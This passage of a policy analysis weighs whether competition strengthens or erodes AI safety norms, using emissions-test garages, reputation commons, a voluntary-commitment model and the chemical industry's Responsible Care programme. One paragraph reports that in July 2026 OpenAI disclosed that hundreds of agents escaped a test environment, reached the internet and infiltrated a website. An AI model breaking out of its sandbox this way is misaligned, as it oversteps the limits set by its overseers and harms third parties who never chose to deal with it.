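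Zuckerberg's confidence in the market depends partly on what he means by alignment. In his August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he defines it as making agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". Customers would pay for that. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* asks what happens when the person values bullying or harassment. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but his incentive argument does not explain why customers would reward a developer for enforcing them.

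To protect outsiders, his essay relies on measures that may be good policies but are not commercial incentives for a developer to be careful. He expects widely available AI to help defenders repair computer systems faster than attackers can break into them, and he wants the police and the military to have more computing power than criminals. Against biological weapons, he proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of cures, with a change of strategy if harmful cases start to appear.

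Parts of the essay could also support the view that competition erodes safety norms. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and thinks that any developer that does not let its AI use substantial computing power to improve itself will "inherently fall behind". He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough capacity to keep up while using most of it to serve people. He thinks developers should coordinate if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that several of the essay's policy proposals would help Meta's business. This is a reason to treat the essay's claims with caution, and the same applies to Anthropic, which profits if customers believe that safety is worth paying for.

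If a two-month lead is so valuable, Meta made a significant sacrifice by delaying Muse for several months, although Meta is the only source for its reasons. The delay is good evidence that a developer will sometimes wait without an agreement. But Muse is a personal agent, and many of its failures would hurt its users, so the case is little evidence of whether Meta would wait as long to protect people who had never used it.

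Liability could fill that gap, because people with no relationship to a company can still sue it. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, sets Zuckerberg's argument beside Meta's recent experience in court. In August the company agreed to pay about $18 billion, by The Express Tribune's figure, to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children. Any board would take a sum that large seriously, but the settlement came after children had been using the platforms for years. If the states were right, the threat of a lawsuit did not prevent the harm.

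Liability makes a developer more careful in advance only if it expects that victims will be able to trace the harm to its model and win in court. In the two-developer example, a developer takes care whatever its rival does only if a disaster costs the winner of the race more than about 455. If victims succeed in only half of cases, damages must exceed about 910 to have the same effect. The developer must also be able to pay. If a court set damages at $10 million for each death, 120,000 deaths would use up Anthropic's entire value of about $1.2 trillion.

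The "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators" that Zuckerberg supports would help with the first of these problems. Independent tests give buyers results to compare and give courts evidence of what a developer knew, but they don't ensure that a company can pay for a catastrophe.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

Competition rewards firms for providing what customers want and can see, and sometimes customers want a firm to break a safety rule. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. Because the state also fixes the price (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the study period), a garage cannot attract motorists by charging less, but it can by passing cars that ought to fail.

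In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. For each garage, they counted the other garages within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the local area.

With each additional garage nearby, the chance of passing rose by 0.07 percentage points in the raw data and by 0.089 points after these adjustments. The increases are small, but only 7% of cars fail the test. The researchers calculate that one more competitor means about one in every hundred cars that should fail gets through.

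The garages had a clear motive to pass cars, because failing one made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year, and the owner's repair business was worth far more than the test. A mechanic could help a car pass by erasing the fault codes stored in its computer. Competition had a larger effect on the models for which this was easiest.

The study also covered 442 garages that tested only their own organisations' vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These garages had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on how leniently garages tested luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages. It increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones. Together, these comparisons make it unlikely that garages in crowded areas simply happened to test cleaner cars.

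This was a legal requirement, with inspectors and penalties. In 2010, the state revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended those of 109. Competition still weakened the standard slightly. At the average rate, six nearby competitors would raise the pass rate by about half a percentage point. Studies of older tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Most of the cheating probably had little to do with the number of rivals within two blocks, although even garages with no rivals that close had competitors further away.

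Competition does not always encourage misconduct, either. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, models markets with many small firms and finds that they are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. The garages had little room to specialise because they sold an identical test at a fixed price. AI developers have more room, since one of them could charge extra for unusually reliable models and leave less careful customers to its rivals.

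The biggest difference is who bears the harm. A motorist whose car wrongly passes an emissions test breathes only a tiny share of the extra smog. A bank that buys an unreliable model suffers directly from the model's mistakes and may also have to compensate its own customers, so it has every reason to punish a developer for cutting corners. A motorist who wants a lenient emissions test might still want a strict brake test. Businesses that buy AI are like the motorist having the brakes tested, at least when it comes to the work the model does for them.

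### Harm to buyers and harm to strangers

The emissions study is therefore a better guide to whether competition will stop AI models from helping a customer hurt someone else than to whether it will make them more accurate. The table groups the main harms by who suffers them, with an assessment of how well each of the three mechanisms deals with them.

| Harm | Who suffers | Buyers' demand | A leader's example | Liability |
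|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and downtime | Mostly the buyer | Strong | Strong, since buyers notice | Useful, but rarely needed |
| Leaks of private data | The buyer and the people in its records | Strong once leaks come to light | Strong if buyers can compare security | Fairly strong, usually afterwards |
| Help with weapons | Strangers | Weak or harmful, since the user wants the help | Possible through staff and public opinion | Weak if the harm is hard to trace or too large to pay for |
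| Loss of control | Strangers, and sometimes buyers | Partial, since buyers want control but can't easily check for it | Possible through staff and public opinion | Works for small incidents, fails for the largest |

Some harms fall into more than one of these categories. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) separate misuse, where people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system pursues the wrong goals, but they expect most real cases to combine several causes. A business may also care about outsiders when they are its own customers. A hospital that leaks its patients' records can expect complaints and lawsuits, so it will want a secure model to protect its patients as well as itself. Buyers have no such reason to demand protection for the victims of a biological weapon made by another customer of the same developer.

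Loss of control is harder to classify. Zuckerberg and Rinehart are right that nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions, so competition should make everyday failures of this kind less common. But some failures occur before a product has any customers. Kitson recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of agents had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated a website. The website's owner had not chosen OpenAI over a competitor, and a customer comparing finished products could not have seen the danger. The owner could at least sue, because the harm was limited and OpenAI had admitted its part in it.

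The same reasoning fails for the largest harms. Wildavsky's method requires surviving each mistake and learning from it, and liability requires a court and a solvent company afterwards. Grey and Segerie define an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover, so neither condition would hold if one occurred. A leading developer's example can still influence rivals before any harm occurs, but the pressure to follow it would have to come mainly from employees and the public, who care about these harms even when customers have no reason to pay for preventing them.

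## The case that it depends on shared damage, visibility and penalties

Most scholars of industry self-regulation think competition can strengthen or erode a safety norm, depending on how the industry is set up. Andrew King of Dartmouth College thinks it is more useful to ask how and when shared programmes work than whether they can, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. On this view, firms keep to a shared standard if one firm's failure hurts them all, someone can check compliance, and breaking the standard costs more than it saves. In Tuck's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King puts penalties first, ahead of impartial checks and a forum where members can change the rules.

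### Shared reputation

One study of car and drug recalls found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more of its market value than the company with the fault, and that a drug recall took 1% off the combined share value of 50 rival drug companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), cite these results as evidence of what King, Lenox and Barnett had earlier called a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and nobody owns. Firms share a reputation when outsiders cannot judge one of them separately from its rivals.

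Governments can also make firms pay for one another's damage. The United States charged every chemical producer a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which of them had filled the dumps. A disaster can increase the harm that one firm's accident does to others. Barnett and King estimate that an average chemical accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and 1.1% in the years just after it.

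Whether AI developers share a reputation probably depends on the kind of failure. Users can compare chatbots, and the rise in Anthropic's downloads after its dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the public sometimes tells developers apart. But few outsiders can judge how well a developer guards against a catastrophe. Barnett and King quote two risk researchers who observed that a train wreck may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, while a small incident in a poorly understood system can have immense consequences if people take it as a warning of worse to come. AI is closer to the poorly understood system, which would make shared reputation strongest for the harms that customers do least to prevent.

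A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to police the others, but also a reason to leave the policing to someone else. Suppose that checking on careless firms costs 12 and prevents losses of 20 across the industry. With ten equal firms, each saves 2, so none will pay 12 alone, and at least seven must share the cost before those paying gain anything. With three equal firms, each saves about 6.7. Two of them can pay 6 each and still gain a little, but each would rather be the third, which pays nothing. A firm that stood to suffer 70% of the losses would save 14, so it would pay the full 12 itself. Lenox thinks something similar kept the largest chemical companies in their programme while others benefited without contributing. By this reasoning, the AI industry, with a few very large developers, is more likely to police itself than an industry of hundreds of small firms.

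Competition is less likely to strengthen safety norms if the least careful firm sets the reputation of the whole industry. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, argues that this is increasingly common. A careful AI developer in such an industry would do better to spend its next million dollars on checking or helping its least careful rival than on improving its own tests, because improving its own tests would not raise the industry's reputation.

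But firms can protect their shared reputation without becoming any safer. Barnett and King list several ways an industry body might do so, including joint lobbying, advertising and quick reassurance after an accident. All of these reduce the damage that one firm's failure does to the others, so the others have less reason to prevent it. In the two-developer example, shared damage likewise did not ensure careful behaviour, though it made such behaviour possible under a wider range of conditions.

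### Clubs and their good name

If free riders can benefit from an industry's reputation, firms can try to build a separate one that only members share. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the economic theory of clubs to voluntary environmental programmes. A club good, such as a golf course, is something many people can use at once but from which its owners can exclude outsiders. Similarly, many firms can hold a programme's certificate at once, but the programme can withhold it from non-members. Members earn the certificate mainly by doing what the programme requires, and in return customers, investors or regulators treat them better than non-members.

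An industry safety programme may fail to keep its benefits from non-members. Barnett and King found that members of the chemical industry's programme were no better protected than non-members when an accident happened at another firm. When non-members get the same benefits, a firm has little reason to join.

Recruiting members is difficult even when the exclusion works. A strict standard makes the certificate more valuable but fewer firms can afford to meet it, while a lax one attracts many firms and changes little. More members make a certificate better known, but if every firm holds it, it no longer identifies the careful firms. Some programmes offer grades for this reason. The LEED scheme for buildings has four, from Certified to Platinum.

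The firms most willing to join a strict club are often those that already meet its standard. Such a club could identify the careful firms perfectly and still leave the industry as dangerous as before, because the careless firms would stay outside. Potoski and Prakash point out that a programme that attracts laggards may do more good, provided it makes them improve.

Getting firms to improve requires preventing shirking, in which a firm joins a program and then ignores its rules. Potoski and Prakash describe outside audits, public disclosure and penalties as three "swords" for preventing it. They also warn that firms shirk for different reasons. A small firm may lack the staff or knowledge to comply and need help more than punishment. Some sociologists think that professional ties and shared norms can prevent much of the shirking, because engineers who know one another learn what their peers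 consider acceptable.

The evidence favours programmes with audits and penalties, though not overwhelmingly. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. Firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations, and Lenox presents the link as a conjecture. Potoski and Prakash report modest improvements in several countries among members of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits. They found no such improvement in studies of Sustainable Slopes, a programme run by the American ski industry.

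A club can also cheat its audience by weakening its standards after it has earned a good name, since reputations change slowly. The body behind ISO 14001 makes this hard by requiring two-thirds of the members who worked on the standard and three-quarters of all members voting to approve any change. An AI developer can revise its own safety framework without anyone else's approval, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

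### When a pledge is informative

Outsiders can take a pledge as evidence that a firm is careful only if a careless firm would lose by making it. Suppose looking safe is worth $10 million to any firm, and keeping the pledge costs a careless firm $15 million but a careful firm only $5 million, because the careful firm already has most of the staff and procedures it needs. The careful firm gains $5 million by pledging and the careless firm would lose $5 million, so only the careful firm pledges.

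Now suppose that nobody audits the firms. The careless firm can then make the pledge and ignore it, paying only 2 for a well-written document and some publicity. It gains 8, more than the careful firm gets from keeping its word. Both firms therefore pledge, and the safety norm collapses into reputational signalling, meaning that outsiders can no longer use the pledges to tell careful firms from firms that only want to look careful.

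The collapse can go further if the careful firm can also ignore its pledge at a cost of 2. Doing so saves it 3, which it can spend on competing.

Audits can reverse this, and the size of the penalty determines how good the audits must be. Suppose a firm caught ignoring its pledge loses the 10 from looking safe and pays a penalty *F*, and let *q* be the chance of catching it. Ignoring the pledge is then worth 8 − *q*(10 + *F*). The careless firm stays out if this value is below zero, and the careful firm keeps its pledge if the value is below 5.

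| Penalty on top of the lost good name | Chance of being caught that keeps the careful firm honest | Chance of being caught that keeps the careless firm out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 30% | more than 80% |
| 10 | more than 15% | more than 40% |
| 30 | more than 7.5% | more than 20% |

If expulsion is the only penalty, auditors must catch more than four cheats in five to keep careless firms out. Between 30% and 80%, the careful firm keeps its pledge while the careless one makes the same pledge and breaks it, which is adverse selection. (The calculation assumes that outsiders go on trusting the pledge. Once they suspect that careless firms are pledging too, looking safe is worth less than 10, and the careful firm may stop bothering.)

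A voluntary club can't raise the fine *F* as high as it likes, because a member can leave rather than pay. It could ask members for a deposit, but a careful firm would hesitate to pay a large one if it thought the auditors might make mistakes.

Barnett and King add that even when a pledge is perfectly audited, outsiders must be able to reward or punish firms individually, for example by choosing whose products to buy. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic can use a pledge to identify the careful developer and still have no way to penalize the others.

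### A model of voluntary commitments

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when firms can choose whether to make a safety pledge but face a penalty for breaking it. In their model, pairs of developers race for a prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds while sharing a market worth 4 per round. A safe developer pays 1 per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but may lose everything in a disaster. The pairs come from a population of 100 developers, who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

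With no pledges or penalties, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Above about 78%, developers learn to be safe on their own. Below about 33%, they take risks and earn more on average than if they had all been safe. Between the two, they also take risks, but all of them would do better by being safe, so only this range needs a remedy.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers agree, before the race, to be safe. The agreement holds only if both accept, and a developer that breaks it loses speed. Either the other developer imposes this penalty and loses some speed itself, or an outside institution imposes it.

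In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy was to offer the agreement, keep it and punish partners that broke it. A developer with this strategy races unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit, so refusing gives a rival no advantage over it. When the risk was low, most developers declined to commit and took risks openly. Penalising every unsafe developer, including those that had promised nothing, could suppress this risk-taking even where it benefited everyone in the race.

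The penalty had to take little speed from the developer imposing it. It worked well when a developer gave up 0.3 units of speed to slow a cheat by 1 unit. When the punisher had to give up 1 unit, which is all the speed a safe developer has, some cheats survived by making the agreement and then breaking it. A weaker penalty from an outside institution also gave worse results in the middle range.

Two features of the model make it more favourable to voluntary pledges than the real industry is likely to be. First, a disaster destroys only the winnings of the developer that took the risk, so the model counts no harm to bystanders. It can therefore treat racing as the best outcome when the chance of disaster is 30%. Counting the public's losses would shrink the range in which firms should be free to stay out of an agreement. Second, the model's agreements are between two developers. If four developers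 agree and a fifth refuses, the four cannot race against the fifth while staying safe with one another, so they must either accept the disadvantage or give up the agreement.

### Whether only a government can penalise

Some people accept that penalties are necessary and conclude that only a government can provide them. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Philippe Fauchet (2026) writes, "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." He wants AI companies to agree on limits first, but he thinks the limits will fail without a global agreement, because a country that adopts them alone faces the same problem as a company that does.

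Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios in March 2026 that it is AI companies' "fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He said they had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, praising the company's refusal but arguing that the public's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy.

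Unlike a club, a law can penalize offenders without their consent and cover firms that never made a pledge. Both firms in the two-developer example would have gained from such a rule. If developers really believed they were trapped in such a race, lobbying for a binding rule was in their interest, and Tegmark's complaint is persuasive.

Amodei replies that early laws would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most serious risks. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These laws make developers' tests and serious incidents visible, but they don't by themselves make unsafe conduct expensive.

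Amodei's objection is weaker against Tegmark's proposal than against detailed regulation. The companies had already written their commitments, so legislators could have made those binding without predicting every danger. But such a law would have barely constrained a company that had promised little. To fix that, legislators would have needed to set a minimum, which would have raised the problem Amodei describes.

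Defenders say that industry bodies know more than a government and can act faster. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that an industry regulating itself lacks some of the knowledge it needs, but a government lacks more. He adds that the industry's members have their own interests, which may distort the rules. Potoski and Prakash note that government policy tends to apply one rule to everyone and is hard to change, especially when parties are deadlocked. Even Fauchet expects any AI standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two.

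Private bodies have sometimes found effective penalties. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, studied the New York Clearing House Association, through which the city's banks settled their debts to one another. They argue that self-regulation can protect a shared reputation if it includes effective penalties and can exclude firms. A clearing house has an unusual advantage because its members need the service it provides. An AI developer excluded from a safety forum would lose much less, since it could go on training and selling models. An AI body would have more power if it controlled access to something developers need, such as insurance or large government contracts.

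The two positions are compatible if the industry writes the detailed rules and the state helps enforce them. King observes that effective programmes often rely on pressure groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, since antitrust law restricts what competitors may do to each other. Lenox suggests several ways governments could help. They could relax antitrust law so that members may punish cheats, though companies might use that freedom to fix prices. They could also favour members when awarding contracts, or publish reliable data about each firm so that its reputation depends on its own conduct. Scholars Strategy Network (2013) also concludes that private efforts may work best as a supplement to government enforcement.

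Rewards for membership can backfire if the programme does not check its members. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of a voluntary programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had promised participants no special treatment, yet its inspection rate fell by 6.6% for them and rose by 8% for other firms. This difference gives firms an incentive to join, but it also means fewer inspections for any firm that joined to hide something.

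AI executives have moved some way towards a combined system. In 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three want independent testing and an American-led body but disagree about Washington's role. The White House and several companies have since released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a largely positive step towards self-regulation. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises it for leaving the companies free to decide how much oversight they will have. In the pledge example, that freedom would let the careless firm choose its own auditor and value of *q*.

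### Four questions for any programme

1. **Do members share the damage?** After a failure at one firm, the others may lose customers, pay more for insurance or face new rules. If its customers simply move to a competitor, the competitor gains from the failure and has no financial reason to prevent it.
2. **Can they see each other's conduct?** Someone other than the firm itself must be able to check whether it is keeping the standard, and must be able to do so before an accident.
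3. **Who can penalise a firm that breaks the rules?** The penalty has to cost the offender more than it saved, and whoever imposes it must be able to afford to. A rival that would lose business by punishing a cheat will often let the matter drop.
4. **Can a firm stay out?** An outsider may keep the benefits of the industry's good name while its competitors pay for them. If it can also use the savings to overtake the members, they will have a reason to leave as well.

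## Responsible Care: a chemical industry programme that began without penalties

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme on safety and pollution, is one of the most closely studied attempts at self-regulation without penalties. For more than a decade, an American company could join, grade its own progress and fall behind without being expelled. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare members' emissions with those of the many chemical companies that never joined.

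### How the programme began

In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself. People farther away judged Dow by their opinion of the whole chemical industry, so running its own plants well did little for its image. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), this convinced Dow and other large companies that they had to act together.

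The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but nobody had to sign it. Several members hesitated to sign because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it as the standard of care after an accident. Their hesitation suggests that a pledge without penalties can still have consequences for a careless company if a court might hold it to the pledge.

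Two events in 1984 led the industry to change its position. A poll showed that the public widely distrusted chemical companies, and the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed at least 3,000 people and injured about 200,000, according to Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994). That year the Canadian association made signing the statement a condition of membership, partly to prevent stricter laws. It later expanded the statement into six codes with 152 requirements and gave new members three years to meet them.

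The American trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version in October 1989. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. All the association's members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

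Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first companies had no deadline for meeting the codes, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any one company was doing. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled any.

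### Members polluted more and improved no faster

King and Lenox used the government's emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted the emissions of each chemical because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. They based the weights on the size of spill that a company must report as an emergency, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for mild ones, such as isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

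They also had to allow for plant size and product, since a large fibre factory will pollute more than a small plant that bottles industrial gases. They estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, for each narrow branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

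Members in 1990 tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than expected for their size and products. This is weak evidence of adverse selection, because the association had imposed the programme on companies that already belonged, and few of them had joined because of it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than those that stayed out, though the link between pollution and membership was about half as strong. The companies that left in those years were dirtier than non-members too, so the programme was not steadily accumulating polluters.

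Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Their scores fell by 0.045 less each year, about a ninth of the typical variation between companies. When each company is compared only with itself at other times, this difference could be due to chance. But few companies joined or left during the period, so that comparison relied on little data. King and Lenox conclude that the programme probably did not speed up members' progress, and are less sure that it slowed them down.

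The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Compared with the late 1980s, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If they are right, members' promises put pressure on their competitors even though members did little to keep those promises. But the data covered only three years before the programme, and members may have already made their easiest cuts.

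### Allowing for who chose to join

Companies' reasons for joining can distort a comparison between members and non-members. If companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, members will look worse than non-members even if the programme works. If companies join when they are already planning large cuts, the programme will appear to have caused cuts that would have happened anyway.

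Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for outside pressures that make a company more likely to join. Suppose local political pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less left to do to meet the programme's codes, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers used pressures like these to predict which plants would be in the programme, then tested whether the plants more likely to be in it polluted less.

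The study's sample covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In the raw figures, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for other companies. An industry official who looked only at these figures could sincerely believe the programme was a success.

After the correction, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9%, roughly as much as the average plant cut in a year. The final analysis, which covered 3,278 plants, estimated the increase in total toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9%, while plants as a whole were cutting theirs by about 4% a year.

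The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. That is doubtful, because a company that finds a better process at one plant will usually want to use it at the others. But this would make the Louisiana plant cleaner for reasons unrelated to the programme, making the programme look better than it was, so this weakness can't explain the unfavourable result.

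Membership might increase pollution by protecting a company from criticism. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" because careless companies were harder to pick out once many had made the same promises. Membership could also help a company argue in court that it had followed accepted practice.

### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. They counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital (*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*).

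To correct for self-selection, they used regulators' pressure on companies over pollution. They reasoned that this pressure could push a company to join but would not otherwise affect accidents at its plants. That may not be entirely true, since a company that replaces old equipment to cut pollution may also reduce the risk of an explosion.

The most likely explanation for the two results is that an accident hurts the company as well as other people, while routine emissions mostly hurt its neighbours. Suppose a company can spend $1 million a year on better valves that would lower the yearly chance of an explosion from 2% to 1%. If an explosion would cost it $150 million, the valves save it $1.5 million a year on average and are worth buying. Now suppose it can spend the same amount on filters that would save its neighbours $3 million a year in medical bills but save the company only $200,000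 in lost materials. The filters would save more money than they cost, but the company would lose $800,000 a year by installing them.

A programme that only spreads good ideas can persuade companies to buy the valves, because managers who hear about them have a reason to want them. Getting companies to buy the filters takes a penalty, a reward or managers who care about the neighbours.

Members also had more reason to press each other about accidents than about emissions. An explosion makes headlines and damages every company's reputation, while the public rarely notices a plant that emits 10% more than it should.

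### Protecting the industry's reputation

Barnett and King found that one company's accident did more damage to other companies' share prices after Bhopal, and that this damage shrank once the industry set up Responsible Care. The programme may therefore have protected the industry's reputation while its members were cutting emissions no faster than non-members.

There are at least two other explanations. Memories of Bhopal were fading, which would have calmed investors even without the programme. If members really were having fewer serious accidents, investors were right to treat each one as less of a warning about the rest of the industry.

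It is less clear that the programme reassured the public. Respondents to a 1999 Canadian survey thought the industry did at best a fair job of limiting risks to health and the environment. Investors may have cared less about the industry's popularity than about whether the next accident would bring expensive laws.

If so, they had some reason for confidence. Moffet and colleagues report that the Canadian association increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members, and that it lobbied against stronger government powers over toxic substances. In Australia, government officials told Gunningham that the industry had delayed rules requiring employers to give workers safety information about hazardous chemicals. The industry persuaded the agency to make this voluntary. It then offered to run the information store itself and give access only to poison centres, emergency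 services and safety authorities, although one of the programme's own codes promised communities a right to know about such hazards.

This failure differs from free riding because the association was using its members' good reputation to keep the law from becoming stricter. A government that relies on a voluntary programme could therefore end up with less protection than it would have had without one, even if the programme does some good.

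### The case for peer pressure

Defenders of Responsible Care think emissions figures don't measure much of what it achieved. Its codes also covered transport, worker safety, emergency planning and relations with local communities. Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox draw on, argued that an industry can change its members' behaviour by changing what they expect of each other. The American association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where careful companies could identify the laggards and press them to improve.

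The best evidence for this view comes from Canada. Chief executives there met every quarter in six regional groups to compare progress and offer help. The association had about 70 members, so each group would have had around a dozen companies, few enough for everyone to notice who was behind. Brian Wastle, who ran the programme, said that telling one's peers "We didn't make it" was so unpleasant that only one company had ever left because it could not meet the minimum standards. Large companies also taught smaller ones how to control emissions, despite some worry about helping competitors.

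Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues do not give the programme all the credit, because the government had also introduced compulsory reporting, set legal limits for some chemicals and sponsored another voluntary scheme. But members and outsiders told them that Responsible Care had helped to spread the cuts to every member instead of leaving them to a few leaders.

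This evidence is weaker than the American studies in one respect. The Canadian association's members owned more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there were few similar companies outside it for comparison. From 1994, teams that included a local resident and a representative of the programme's outside advisory panel also checked each company's management. The Canadian record may therefore show the combined effect of peer pressure and checks involving outsiders, rather than the effect of peer pressure alone.

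In the United States, a team that included Nash interviewed managers at 16 medium-sized members in 1995. Some companies said the programme had changed little except their paperwork, and others used it mainly to promote themselves. A third group found it a useful tool, and a few companies described it as a whole new way of thinking. How much a company did in its own plants seemed to depend on how much its managers already cared.

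But nearly all 16 had changed how they dealt with outsiders. They involved more employees in community relations, and every one had started checking the safety of the companies that transported its chemicals. King and Lenox's emissions data could not have shown either change.

Gunningham was more sceptical about peer pressure. He thought many companies might be willing to contribute their share, rather than cheat, if they could be sure that their competitors would do the same, but a programme in which companies "grade their own exam papers" could not give them that assurance. Shaming also works best on well-known companies, while many of the worst polluters were small companies that the public had never heard of. The association for Australia's smaller chemical makers left the programme, complaining about its cost and having to reveal commercial secrets.

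### Customers who could refuse to buy

Small companies had more to fear from their large customers and suppliers than from the trade association. Under Responsible Care, chemical manufacturers were supposed to check how their distributors stored and handled chemicals. A manufacturer could stop supplying a distributor that failed. Antitrust law made it much harder for a group of competitors to cut off one of their own. Dow, for example, inspected new buyers of hazardous chemicals before agreeing to supply them.

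Distributors soon grew tired of undergoing a different inspection for every supplier. In 1991 their own association, the National Association of Chemical Distributors, started a programme that Nash describes as much stricter than Responsible Care. The association suspended several companies for missing a reporting deadline, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. Nine more lost their membership for refusing inspections by independent auditors, which became compulsory in 1998. The association did not publish the names of the companies it expelled.

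The distributors' programme was one of four in a comparison that Lenox describes, in which the programmes with a history of expulsions avoided an influx of polluters. Expulsions may have been possible among distributors because they needed their suppliers' approval to stay in business, which gave them a reason to accept strict checks and stay in the association. A chemical manufacturer that left Responsible Care could usually go on selling as before.

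Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", because large companies set rules for the smaller ones that traded with them. It put no pressure on the large companies themselves. Gunningham found that a manufacturer would hesitate to drop a cheap but careless supplier unless it was confident that its competitors would drop the supplier too. Competition between the large companies could therefore weaken the programme's only serious penalty.

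### The move to outside certification

The American association had considered outside checks from early on. In 1993 it decided to add them to the programme and expected that they might become compulsory within two or three years. Instead they stayed optional for about a decade, and by July 2000 only about half of its members had gone through one.

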